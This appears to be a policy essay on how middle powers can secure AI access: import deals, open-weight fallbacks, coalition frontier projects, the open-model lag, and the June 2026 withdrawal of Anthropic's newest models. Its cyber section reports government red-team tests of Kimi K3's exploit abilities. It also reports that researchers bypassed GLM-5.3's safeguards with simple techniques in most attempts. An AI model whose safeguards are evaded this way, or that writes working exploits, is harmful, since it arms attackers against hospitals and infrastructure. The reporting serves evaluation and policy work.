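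The fallback could also weaken with age. A government can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but it needs developers to keep releasing new ones. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that China's commerce ministry has proposed requiring approval before companies share frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. They also report a US order that restricts DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in federal civilian procurement. According to Mozilla, the US government also debated a ban on open weights but decided against it.

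The supply of open-weight models looks healthy for now. *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, lists major releases from France, China and the United States within eight days in October and November 2026. But the American and French models both draw on Chinese work. The American model was trained partly on Kimi K3's reasoning, and some of the French model's design came from DeepSeek. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the others would probably slow down too.

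### An excuse for any spending?

Almost any ministry can argue that its own layer is strategic, so costs can grow quickly. Brookings starts from the modest aim of preserving choice and arrives at a cost of several hundred billion dollars over several years for a joint effort in physical and industrial AI. It acknowledges that the most plausible level of public funding is tens of billions. The larger sum covers a whole coalition, including its energy and semiconductors, but spending on that scale is closer to building independently than to keeping a fallback.

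Supporters reply that choosing layers also means turning projects down. The four questions from Tanner and colleagues should rule out layers where a government can't improve its position. Tanner and colleagues also warn that "sovereign AI" can become a cover for protectionism, and tell the EU not to spread computing centres across every member state. Brookings advises against duplicating a usable open-weight model "for symbolic reasons". These warnings are sensible, but nearly every layer looks critical to someone, and the people answering the four questions will often be those who want the money.

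This position assumes that dependence is dangerous only where no substitute exists. Anyone asking for money on these grounds should therefore be able to name the service that would stop and the system that would take over, and show that somebody has tried switching between them. The tax authority's server meets this harder test, but a national model that no public service is ready to use does not, whatever other reasons there may be to build it.

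## The case for building independently

Supporters of independence think a fallback isn't good enough because it leaves a country with a weaker model in emergencies, when it most needs a strong one. Some also expect a country that rents most of its technology from American companies to end up poorer as well as vulnerable. In September 2026, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe must build its own AI or risk being cut off (Stan 2026, *Lagarde*).

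The case for building independently has two quite different versions. In one, a group of democracies trains a frontier model together. In the other, so far mostly a European programme, countries leave the frontier race to others and build up their own suppliers of cloud services, software and chips. Both versions assume that the United States is an unreliable supplier. The case for a joint frontier model also assumes that the best models are worth almost any price, while building up suppliers makes more sense if ordinary models are enough for most work.

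### A frontier model built by a coalition

Leicht, the main advocate of importing, wrote the most detailed plan for a joint frontier project, *The Moonshot*, just after the June shutdown. Leicht predicts that "in the real world, none of this will happen", and says readers can treat it either as a plan to send to their superiors or as a reductio ad absurdum, which shows that an idea is hopeless by working out what it would involve.

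The plan assumes that no contract or shared interest can secure reliable access to American models, and that frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military lead. If both assumptions are true, a country without a frontier model depends on the goodwill of whoever has one, and the plan is reasonable even at a very high price. Leicht has usually disputed these assumptions, but thought after June that the evidence was moving in their favour.

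A cheaper project is useless on these premises. If Washington stops anyone outside America from using the best models, a company a few months behind the frontier can't replace them, and it will probably fall further behind because it can't distil or even observe them. If Washington allows access, importing the best models is cheaper than building ones that trail them. But this argument doesn't account for a cut-off that lasts only weeks, as June's did. Most public services could get through one with a weaker model.

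No single middle power could pay for the project or withstand the American pressure it would attract. Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founders. The EU has most of the money and industry, Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome, but Leicht doubts they would reliably join, given their ties to Washington and need for security guarantees. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without a full vote.

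The coalition would set up a company that works like a private AI developer, with a small group of founders in charge and governments providing most of the money. It would buy the useful parts of Mistral, Cohere and similar companies but drop their structures and brands, because Leicht thinks top researchers see those companies as failed players. Each government would appoint a "project czar" of roughly ministerial rank to deal with the company, so that other officials stay out of the technical work. The governments would own the company, much as they once did with Airbus, and could sell some of their shares later.

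### $500 billion over four years

Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. The individual items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
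| Rented compute and public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Energy, grid improvements and power plants | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The largest item covers about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation or similar, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. Each chip and its share of the building would cost roughly $92,000 to $100,000. Leicht bases the quantity on what one major American lab has already scheduled, assuming the project would need less compute for customers and more for research. Semafor put American AI compute at 25 gigawatts in July 2026, so the finished project would have between a fifth and a quarter of that amount.

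Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude, and some items look wrong. The budget allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at the stated $5–8 million a year each, they would cost at most $4.8 billion. The $3 billion for energy seems low, since five gigawatts running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, and $3 billion would cover only one such year at around $68 a megawatt-hour. Both errors would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

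The $80 billion for limiting opposition is a bigger worry because it is almost impossible to check. It would pay for what Leicht calls a package of bribes: cheaper industrial electricity, money for regions that host data centres, and "AI dividends" for people the project harms.

Spread evenly, the project would cost $125 billion a year, about 0.5% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is very roughly $25 trillion. Rich countries can afford this, and Leicht points out that they spent hundreds of billions on shielding their economies from Covid and the energy crisis. Grimm and a colleague write in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that Germany spends $114 billion on defence, slightly less than the project's yearly cost. But according to the same essay, Meta will spend $125 billion on chips alone this year and is still failing to catch up with the leaders.

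Europe's actual plans are much smaller. In July 2026 the EU opened a call meant to raise over €30 billion ($34 billion) of public and private money for seven large AI data centres, or "gigafactories", as Shelton (2026) reported in *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own*. That is about 7 per cent of Leicht's total. In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the European Commission also uses the word "frontier" for an open model in all 24 official EU languages, which an Italian-led consortium will build. Leicht complains that the Commission regularly waters down good ideas, including the gigafactories and its frontier initiative.

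Electricity may be the easier part. Leicht would spread the sites across places with spare supply, such as Scandinavia, Iberia, Australia and the nuclear-powered grids of France and Finland. Even Germany, which has a reputation for slow construction, built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 gas crisis. But the data-centre companies that Grimm and a colleague interviewed all said that Europe wouldn't get such sites at scale without subsidies, partly because its power is expensive. The need for subsidies is less of an obstacle for a project that governments are already paying for.

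### The chips would still be American

A coalition with its own frontier model would no longer need permission from an American developer. It would still need American chips, almost certainly made in Taiwan, and Washington could block them. Leicht's project would therefore shift the coalition's dependence from models to chips rather than end it. That shift has some value because chips already installed would keep working if Washington blocked new ones.

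Leicht calls getting these chips the hard part and suggests two ways to do it. Nvidia might lobby for the sale, since it wants many buyers rather than a few very large ones, and it has more influence with the current administration than Anthropic does. The coalition could also threaten to withhold what the American chip supply depends on, such as ASML's most advanced lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield". The coalition would only have to persuade Washington that stopping the exports is more trouble than letting them continue.

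The shield depends on Americans believing that they are comfortably ahead and that the project will probably fail, so it is most useful while the project is weak. Leicht accepts that if the project began to succeed, American intelligence agencies might push to cut off its chips. A ban on chip exports would halt the project's deliveries at once, but existing lithography machines could keep making chips for American labs for some time after new ones stopped arriving. The threat would also use up leverage that the same countries could otherwise apply to getting access to American models.

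Besides chips, the project would need AI agents from America. Agents now do much of the work inside frontier labs, and the project wouldn't have good ones of its own until it had built a good model. Leicht would have it buy access from an American developer, but Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building frontier language models. A competitor might sell access, but otherwise the project would start with slower tools than the companies it was trying to catch.

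Washington could also retaliate in areas outside AI, such as trade or defence. Grimm and a colleague note that Eastern European countries need American troops to deter Russia, so they might give in early. The two also suspect that the difficulty of coordinating the whole EU in a stand-off over model access could outweigh the strength it adds.

### Defectors, researchers and a moving target

It would be easier for the United States to persuade one member to leave. If Britain had joined, for example, Washington could offer it large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse. The proposed remedy is to have members irrevocably commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the start, and forfeit their shares if they leave early. This should stop a government from withdrawing casually. It would do less to protect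 the coercion shield, because a member can keep its shares and still refuse to join an export ban that annoys the United States.

The project would also have to recruit people who already have well-paid and interesting jobs. Leicht wants about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff, many of them from frontier labs. Recruits from the labs would bring engineering skill and knowledge of how the labs work. Leicht describes acquiring that knowledge as a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. It may not work for much longer, because labs are dividing their research into separate compartments, so each employee will know less that is useful elsewhere. Salaries would have to be high, since a government project can't offer shares that might make its staff rich.

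Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of leading AI development grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model two years after launch if things go well. At that rate, costs would rise between fourfold and twelvefold over those two years. Leicht expects American labs to add compute beyond their present plans, but a fixed four-year budget leaves little room if they add more than he expects.

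Reaching the frontier once wouldn't be enough either. Leicht says it "helps for about three months". American developers pay for their next model partly out of sales of the current one, while the project would start with almost no customers. Leicht would have the project sell first to governments and high-security users. It might then need protectionist rules to push private companies towards its models. Such rules would do limited harm only if the models were as good as American ones.

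Supporters of building independently can point to China. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that Beijing's planning and investment since deep learning took off in 2012 created a second AI power, and that Europe could become a third without overtaking either. China shows that a determined state can start behind and get close to the frontier. But China had one government, a huge home market and more than a decade, and it still struggles to make enough good chips. A coalition that has to agree on everything and has perhaps four years is in a worse position.

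A better reply is that progress at the frontier might slow down. Grimm and a colleague, who oppose a European effort, say their case depends on increasing returns. Labs with better models earn more and use those models to build the next ones, so other labs fall further behind. They admit that many smart people doubt this. If progress slowed, a European developer could catch up, but frontier models would also be a less decisive advantage, which would remove one reason to spend $500 billion.

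### Caffarra's case for owning the stack

Cristina Caffarra objects to industrial partnerships with American labs and would put the effort into building European alternatives. She chairs the EuroStack Industry Foundation, which represents European technology companies and promotes European suppliers at every layer of the technology stack. Its members would profit from the policies it recommends, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

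In October 2026 Caffarra wrote that "Alliance Engine", Leicht's plan for pairing European factories with American models, treats a question of power as one of contract design. The question of power is who controls the system once the factory and the model are integrated. Europe has already lost the contest for control in cloud computing, and Caffarra expects it to lose again unless it has its own stack. Without one, the partnership would mean "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory".

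Switching AI suppliers is hard partly because of how companies sell AI. In a July 2026 reply to critics, EuroStack says that the top American models are available only through the largest American providers' clouds. A German machine-tool maker that wants AI agents to diagnose faults will probably buy the model, the cloud and much of the surrounding software together. Its records and working routines then build up in that cloud. If a European developer later offers an equally good model, the manufacturer has to move all of this before it can switch.

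Grimm and a colleague have a less gloomy view of the same history. Google made a lot of money in Europe, but Europeans got Search, Maps and Gmail. Countries have usually caught up economically by importing foreign technology. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea did well by joining global manufacturing, while Mexico, Brazil and Argentina lost decades trying to replace imports. These examples weaken the case for keeping American technology out more than they weaken Caffarra's, which accepts that Europe will go on using it and mostly seeks a larger share of the profits and some protection from a cut-off. South Korea also built large companies of its own while importing technology.

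### EuroStack and its price

Two programmes share the name EuroStack but differ on funding. *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, sets out the better-known one. It divides digital technology into seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud, software, and data and AI. At each layer, Europe would develop shared components, such as a sovereign cloud and a common system for exchanging data. The report rejects complete self-sufficiency as infeasible and undesirable.

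Bria and colleagues estimate that EuroStack would cost €300 billion over ten years, starting with €10 billion for demonstration projects chosen by open competition. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank that supported the report, says the money would come from the EU, national governments, philanthropies and the private sector. At the exchange rate in the gigafactory announcement, €300 billion is about $340 billion, roughly what Leicht's project would spend on chips, data centres and staff alone, but EuroStack would spread the money across seven layers and more than twice as many years.

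The industry group disowns the €300 billion figure. According to *Again: EuroStack is an Industrial Project*, a post on Caffarra's newsletter, companies strongly disliked the idea of the Commission handing out that much money indiscriminately. The group wants public bodies to buy European, and it tries to match private customers with European suppliers who can meet their requirements. Private investors should then fund development because they can see that there will be buyers. One example of public demand is the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which is already replacing Microsoft products with open-source software.

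This version looks almost free in a government budget, but users lose out if European services cost more or work less well. Estimates of that cost are disputed. In *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions* (Hale, 2026), a technology lobby group says the Commission's figures are very inaccurate, though the group has as obvious an interest as EuroStack does.

The industry group EuroStack mainly wants to increase demand. It says that Europe has the technology and money to build data centres but too few customers, whereas American providers can fill theirs with existing customers. Rules that favour European suppliers could bring in more customers. But data-centre companies told Grimm and a colleague that they needed subsidies, which suggests that a lack of customers isn't the only problem. Electricity is also expensive, and more customers wouldn't lower its price.

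Some of the supply is starting to appear. In *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack* (Stan, 2026), two companies promise Europe AI "entirely on its own terms", using servers built in France and a cloud from the group that owns Lidl. But those servers still need processors, and Europe makes 9 per cent of the world's microchips while using about 20 per cent, according to Bria and colleagues. Intel has delayed a €30 billion factory in Germany that was supposed to help narrow that gap, and even that factory wouldn't have ended Europe's dependence on Taiwan for leading AI chips.

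So EuroStack would also run largely on foreign chips, at least for AI. It could still make Europe safer, because a European company would control the machines already installed. It couldn't replace the frontier models, and EuroStack says it won't create a challenger to them. As insurance, it does support a shared open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier. In practice, this is close to the fallback position plus a large industrial policy.

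The United States hasn't needed to retaliate very hard against Europe so far. In *Magical thinking won't make Europe an AI power*, Caffarra describes how American technology firms lobbied against a French proposal for a "European preference" in industrial policy, often through American officials, and how political leaders then began to distance themselves from it. In June 2026 the EU presented a package on chips, cloud and energy to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese suppliers (Adshead, 2026, *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle*). But its plans for sovereign clouds do not fully exclude American companies (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*). A coalition that gives way to lobbying over cloud contracts would probably find it much harder to withstand pressure over a frontier project.

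### Could a different kind of AI help?

Both versions would be easier if Europe didn't need enormous language models. People who hope for this mean two separate things, one much more speculative than the other.

A more speculative hope is that a new method will overtake today's models. Candidates include "world models", which are meant to learn how physical surroundings behave, though Leicht says nobody seems to agree on what they are. Ami, a lab founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, are looking for alternatives. Leicht calls these efforts long shots but not foolish. They may find nothing, or something that doesn't compete on the most important tasks, and a frontier developer may well succeed first. Such research is cheap next to $500 billion, so it is worth funding at fairly low odds, but a government can't plan its cyber defences around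 it.

The more modest hope is that many tasks don't require a frontier model. In *Europe's second chance on AI*, Candelon, Evgeniou and Ramge (2026) expect the next wave of AI to be less about chatbots and more about machinery, which would suit Europe's industrial strengths. Predicting when a particular pump will fail, for example, depends more on good pump records than on a model's ability to write essays. Ströbele Romero reports that the European Commission now backs industrial uses instead of developing its own highly capable models.

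Caffarra supports industrial AI but warns that talk of "new model architectures" won't remove Europe's dependence on foreign infrastructure. Even a small model for pumps often runs on an American cloud today. Caffarra suspects the idea is popular with politicians because it promises a revival without a confrontation with Washington.

Whether small models are good enough is also an unsettled factual question. Leicht's "Alliance Engine" says that specialised approaches seem to do badly on both cost and quality. Caffarra objects that this claim comes from the frontier labs' own announcements. The objection is fair, but EuroStack also gives no test results for its claim that giant models make little sense for industrial uses. If the labs are right, a European factory that avoids their models will lose business to one that uses them, regardless of who owns the cloud.

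## How much better frontier models are than the alternatives

A country could lose its American supplier and barely notice if a free model can do nearly everything the best one can. Otherwise, the spare server at the tax authority would be a poor substitute. The three positions rest on different guesses about how much better frontier models are, and there is now a fair amount of evidence to check them against.

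### Carnegie's four worlds

The premium matters more when the frontier is moving quickly. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., October 2026) describes four possible worlds, based on whether progress is fast or slow and whether the premium is large or small.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and frontier models are much better than the alternatives. One company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy, more compute keeps producing big gains, and the United States has the means and the incentive to restrict access. Winter-Levy thinks the best option for some countries is to hold something the frontier supply chain needs, or to find another form of interdependence that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. A fallback helps less here because it quickly becomes outdated.

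The other three scenarios, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage, fit the remaining combinations fairly naturally. Tiered Access suits a large premium with slow progress. The best models are still hard to replace, but governments have time to bargain over who gets them, and an agreement signed this year will still cover something valuable in three years. Importing on negotiated terms looks strongest in this scenario.

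When frontier models are only slightly better than the alternatives, the suitable strategy depends on how fast AI progresses. Transform or Die suits fast progress. Everyone can then get powerful AI, including competitors and criminals, and countries that reorganise their companies and public services too slowly lose out. Adopt for Advantage suits slow progress, when AI is closer to an ordinary technology and a country gains by using it well. Open-weight models and competent civil servants would meet much of its need, and a $500 billion frontier project would be a waste.

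Winter-Levy concedes that the two variables are connected, since scaling up compute may both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. For governments that don't know which scenario they will face, the paper recommends seeking leverage at supply-chain chokepoints, which is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones. It cites Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors as a big bet that succeeded. But Taiwan is an easy example to choose in hindsight, and a finance minister would also want to know how many countries made similar bets and lost.

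Even if frontier models were only slightly better than the alternatives, that wouldn't make a country independent either. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out a different set of four scenarios, based on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to compete. In "Brent Crude AI", models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only enormous companies can afford to produce them. Buyers can easily switch suppliers but still have to buy from one of these companies.

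### Converting points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed frontier models on the index by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months, or about 7 points. Mozilla put it at 5 points on 1 September 2026, though one day's reading is noisier than an average.

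We can convert a gap in points into months by measuring the time between an open model's release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first closed model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, and scored 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, about 8 points higher. For Kimi K2.6, a gap of about 8 points therefore corresponded to a lag of about five months.

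The number of months that a gap in points represents depends on the speed of progress. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, the top score rose by about 6 points in five months. It then rose by almost 10 more points in six months, reaching 169 by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A 5-point gap equals about four months of progress at the earlier pace and three at the later one. If the frontier speeds up, a country that stays four months behind therefore falls further behind in ability.

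A short lag in time can also hide a large gap in performance. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60.

### The lag depends on the test

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, from 3 December, which use Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, an index designed for comparisons over time. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test in which models reason about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

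| Test | Date | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | Several | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |

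A government that won't run Chinese models nearly doubles its lag, going by the two December figures. The lag also grows the longer a government keeps the same model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag are the time since then. A ministry that installed it in December and didn't replace it for a year would end up about 15 months behind.

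A good month for open models can be misleading. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line to predict, not entirely seriously, that the gap would reach zero around 3 December. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. The prediction had briefly looked close to right in October. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of three leading closed models and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of this difference may come from changes to the index, since Artificial Analysis replaces its tests from time to time.

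### Real work

How well models do actual jobs matters more to a government than their index scores. There is less evidence on job performance, and it is mixed.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) distrust comparisons on one fixed set of benchmarks because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. If so, open models are already good enough for a lot of work that customers pay for.

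Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and drafting short research reports. Each model got its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. None reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks at one research group is a small sample, but they look more like a ministry's work than most benchmarks do.

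Mozilla, which supports open models, groups tasks by how closely open models match frontier ones. Kimi K3 leads in building website interfaces and almost ties with OpenAI's Sol on one test of terminal work (88.3 against 88.8). But it trails Anthropic's Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, which under the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 per cent of the time. The gap is wider on long documents. On a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 per cent. Vendors ran most of these tests themselves.

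In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 17 per cent named poor model performance as a challenge and 27 per cent named infrastructure costs. This fits the tax authority's situation, where a decent model is easy to find but harder to run.

### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Governments have directly compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly evaluated Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

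ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs websites' code in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, scored 24 per cent. Top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best closed models reached on about half the tasks.

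The second test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for being easy to detect, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

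The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers get the models with safeguards on and may find that they refuse to help. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore compares what the American government or a trusted partner could use with what anyone can download. It is much weaker evidence about which model a hospital's security team should choose, because an open model that helps could sometimes be more useful to them than a better one that refuses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. The testers also ran only some of their usual evaluations, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score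 is based on ExploitBench alone.

Open models soon passed the point where Kimi K3 had stopped. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced its first model with that ability five months earlier and given it only to selected defenders. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

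The next Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, may be an exception to this trend. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing it. Defenders also write exploits to check whether a flaw is real, so the model may help them less than its general scores suggest.

### What could change the gap

Rising costs at the frontier should widen the gap. At the growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, developing leading AI will cost 8 to 43 times as much after three years, and many followers will run out of money well before then.

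The price of any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Mozilla calculates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. So a government will probably be able to get 2026 abilities for very little in 2029, though it may have to pay more than ever for that year's frontier abilities. But in August 2026 DeepSeek more than doubled its charge for output, the first list-price rise for an open model in Mozilla's data, although a government running downloaded weights on its own machines would not have had to pay the increase.

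Followers can also save money by improving a base model they already have. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and got much closer to the frontier without paying for a new one. Maier attributes the improvement mainly to further reinforcement learning.

Distillation saves money too, but it needs a stronger model to copy. The follower has to buy that model's answers in large numbers without its developer noticing and closing the account. Distillation also misses whatever the model refuses to answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. This may be because public American models refuse most such requests, which leaves few answers to learn from. Winter-Levy's Chokepoint World assumes that the leading labs learn to block distillation altogether. If they do, the lag should start to grow within a release or two.

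Progress at the frontier could also slow for lack of money. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most frontier labs have a debt-to-income ratio that few other industries would tolerate. If investors cut their funding, developers behind the frontier would have time to catch up, and a country that had spent heavily to secure the best models would have overpaid.

### The cryptography findings

All of these lags are between publicly available models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and nobody outside the labs can measure that part of the gap.

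Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement in December 2026 that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a briefing from the United States.

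Even a middle power with contracts for every commercial model would have learned this only when the public did. Britain learned more because it is a close ally, and developers don't sell that kind of access. An open-weight fallback would not have helped, and a joint frontier project would have helped only if its models matched the leaders' private ones.

Fixing the weaknesses is easier than finding them, because any country can adopt the newer American "post-quantum" encryption standards, which are unaffected. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The United States gained time and a better idea of which systems to fix first. That helps an intelligence agency a lot, but it does very little for a hospital that has to wait for its software supplier to send an update.

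### When last year's model is enough

For some tasks, the standard a model has to meet doesn't rise when other people get better models. A doctor's patient summary that was accurate and clear last year is just as good today. The same is true of answering taxpayers' questions or predicting when a pump will fail. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier is sufficient for these tasks if it already does them well enough.

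The standard is higher when someone is competing with you or attacking you. A 63 per cent preference for the better model's work hardly matters in an internal memo, but it could matter a great deal in a bid that only one company can win. In cyber defence, better models can harm a country even if it doesn't use them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", when a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures strained the people who respond to cyberattacks.

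How good a model a defender needs depends on who is attacking. Criminals can download GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. A tax authority running the same model would have roughly the same capabilities as those criminals, but far weaker ones than a foreign intelligence service with a private frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, still account for most successful intrusions. An authority that takes months to install updates should probably fix that before paying for a better model, especially now that an attacker can produce an exploit before the update arrives.

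### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would come from trials in ordinary offices. A tax authority could give one group of staff a frontier model and another the best open-weight model its machines can run, then compare errors, complaints and hours worked without telling the reviewers which group was which. If the difference was small after several months, the case for a cheap fallback would be very strong for that kind of work. The June withdrawal allows a rougher test, because companies that relied on the two models lost them at the same time. Comparing their output during those weeks with that of similar companies using other suppliers would give some idea of what they had gained by paying the premium.

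For competitive industries, the trial would have to run for a year or more and measure lost customers as well as hours saved, because on Leicht's argument firms with weaker models will lose sales even if their staff are happy with the tools. For cyber defence, the evaluation of Kimi K3 should be repeated on networks with active defenders, and with the closed models' safeguards set as they would be for a foreign government.

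The hardest data to get are the dates when each lab first reached a given ability in private. If outside evaluators published them, they would show whether the measured lag of three to seven months is about right, as it would be if labs reached each ability only weeks before public release. If labs reached them a year before release, the premium would be much larger than it appears from any public index, and an import agreement that covered only public models would leave out much of it.

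## How easily foreign access can be cut off

Even a very good foreign model is useful only while buyers have access to it, and that access can end quickly. The best evidence is from June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models three days after their release.

### From invitation to shutdown

Until then, allies had been getting more access. In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, named India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider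 Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would join too.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5, which had strict safeguards against hacking, went on general sale, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff, from using either model in America or abroad. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, says they were off by midnight that day.

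Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. But some companies' software moves to the newest model automatically, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that these companies might face interruptions. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

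American organisations regained access first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. In practice, these partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company as still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners. The public abroad could therefore use Fable 5 again while some allied organisations that defend critical infrastructure were still waiting for Mythos 5.

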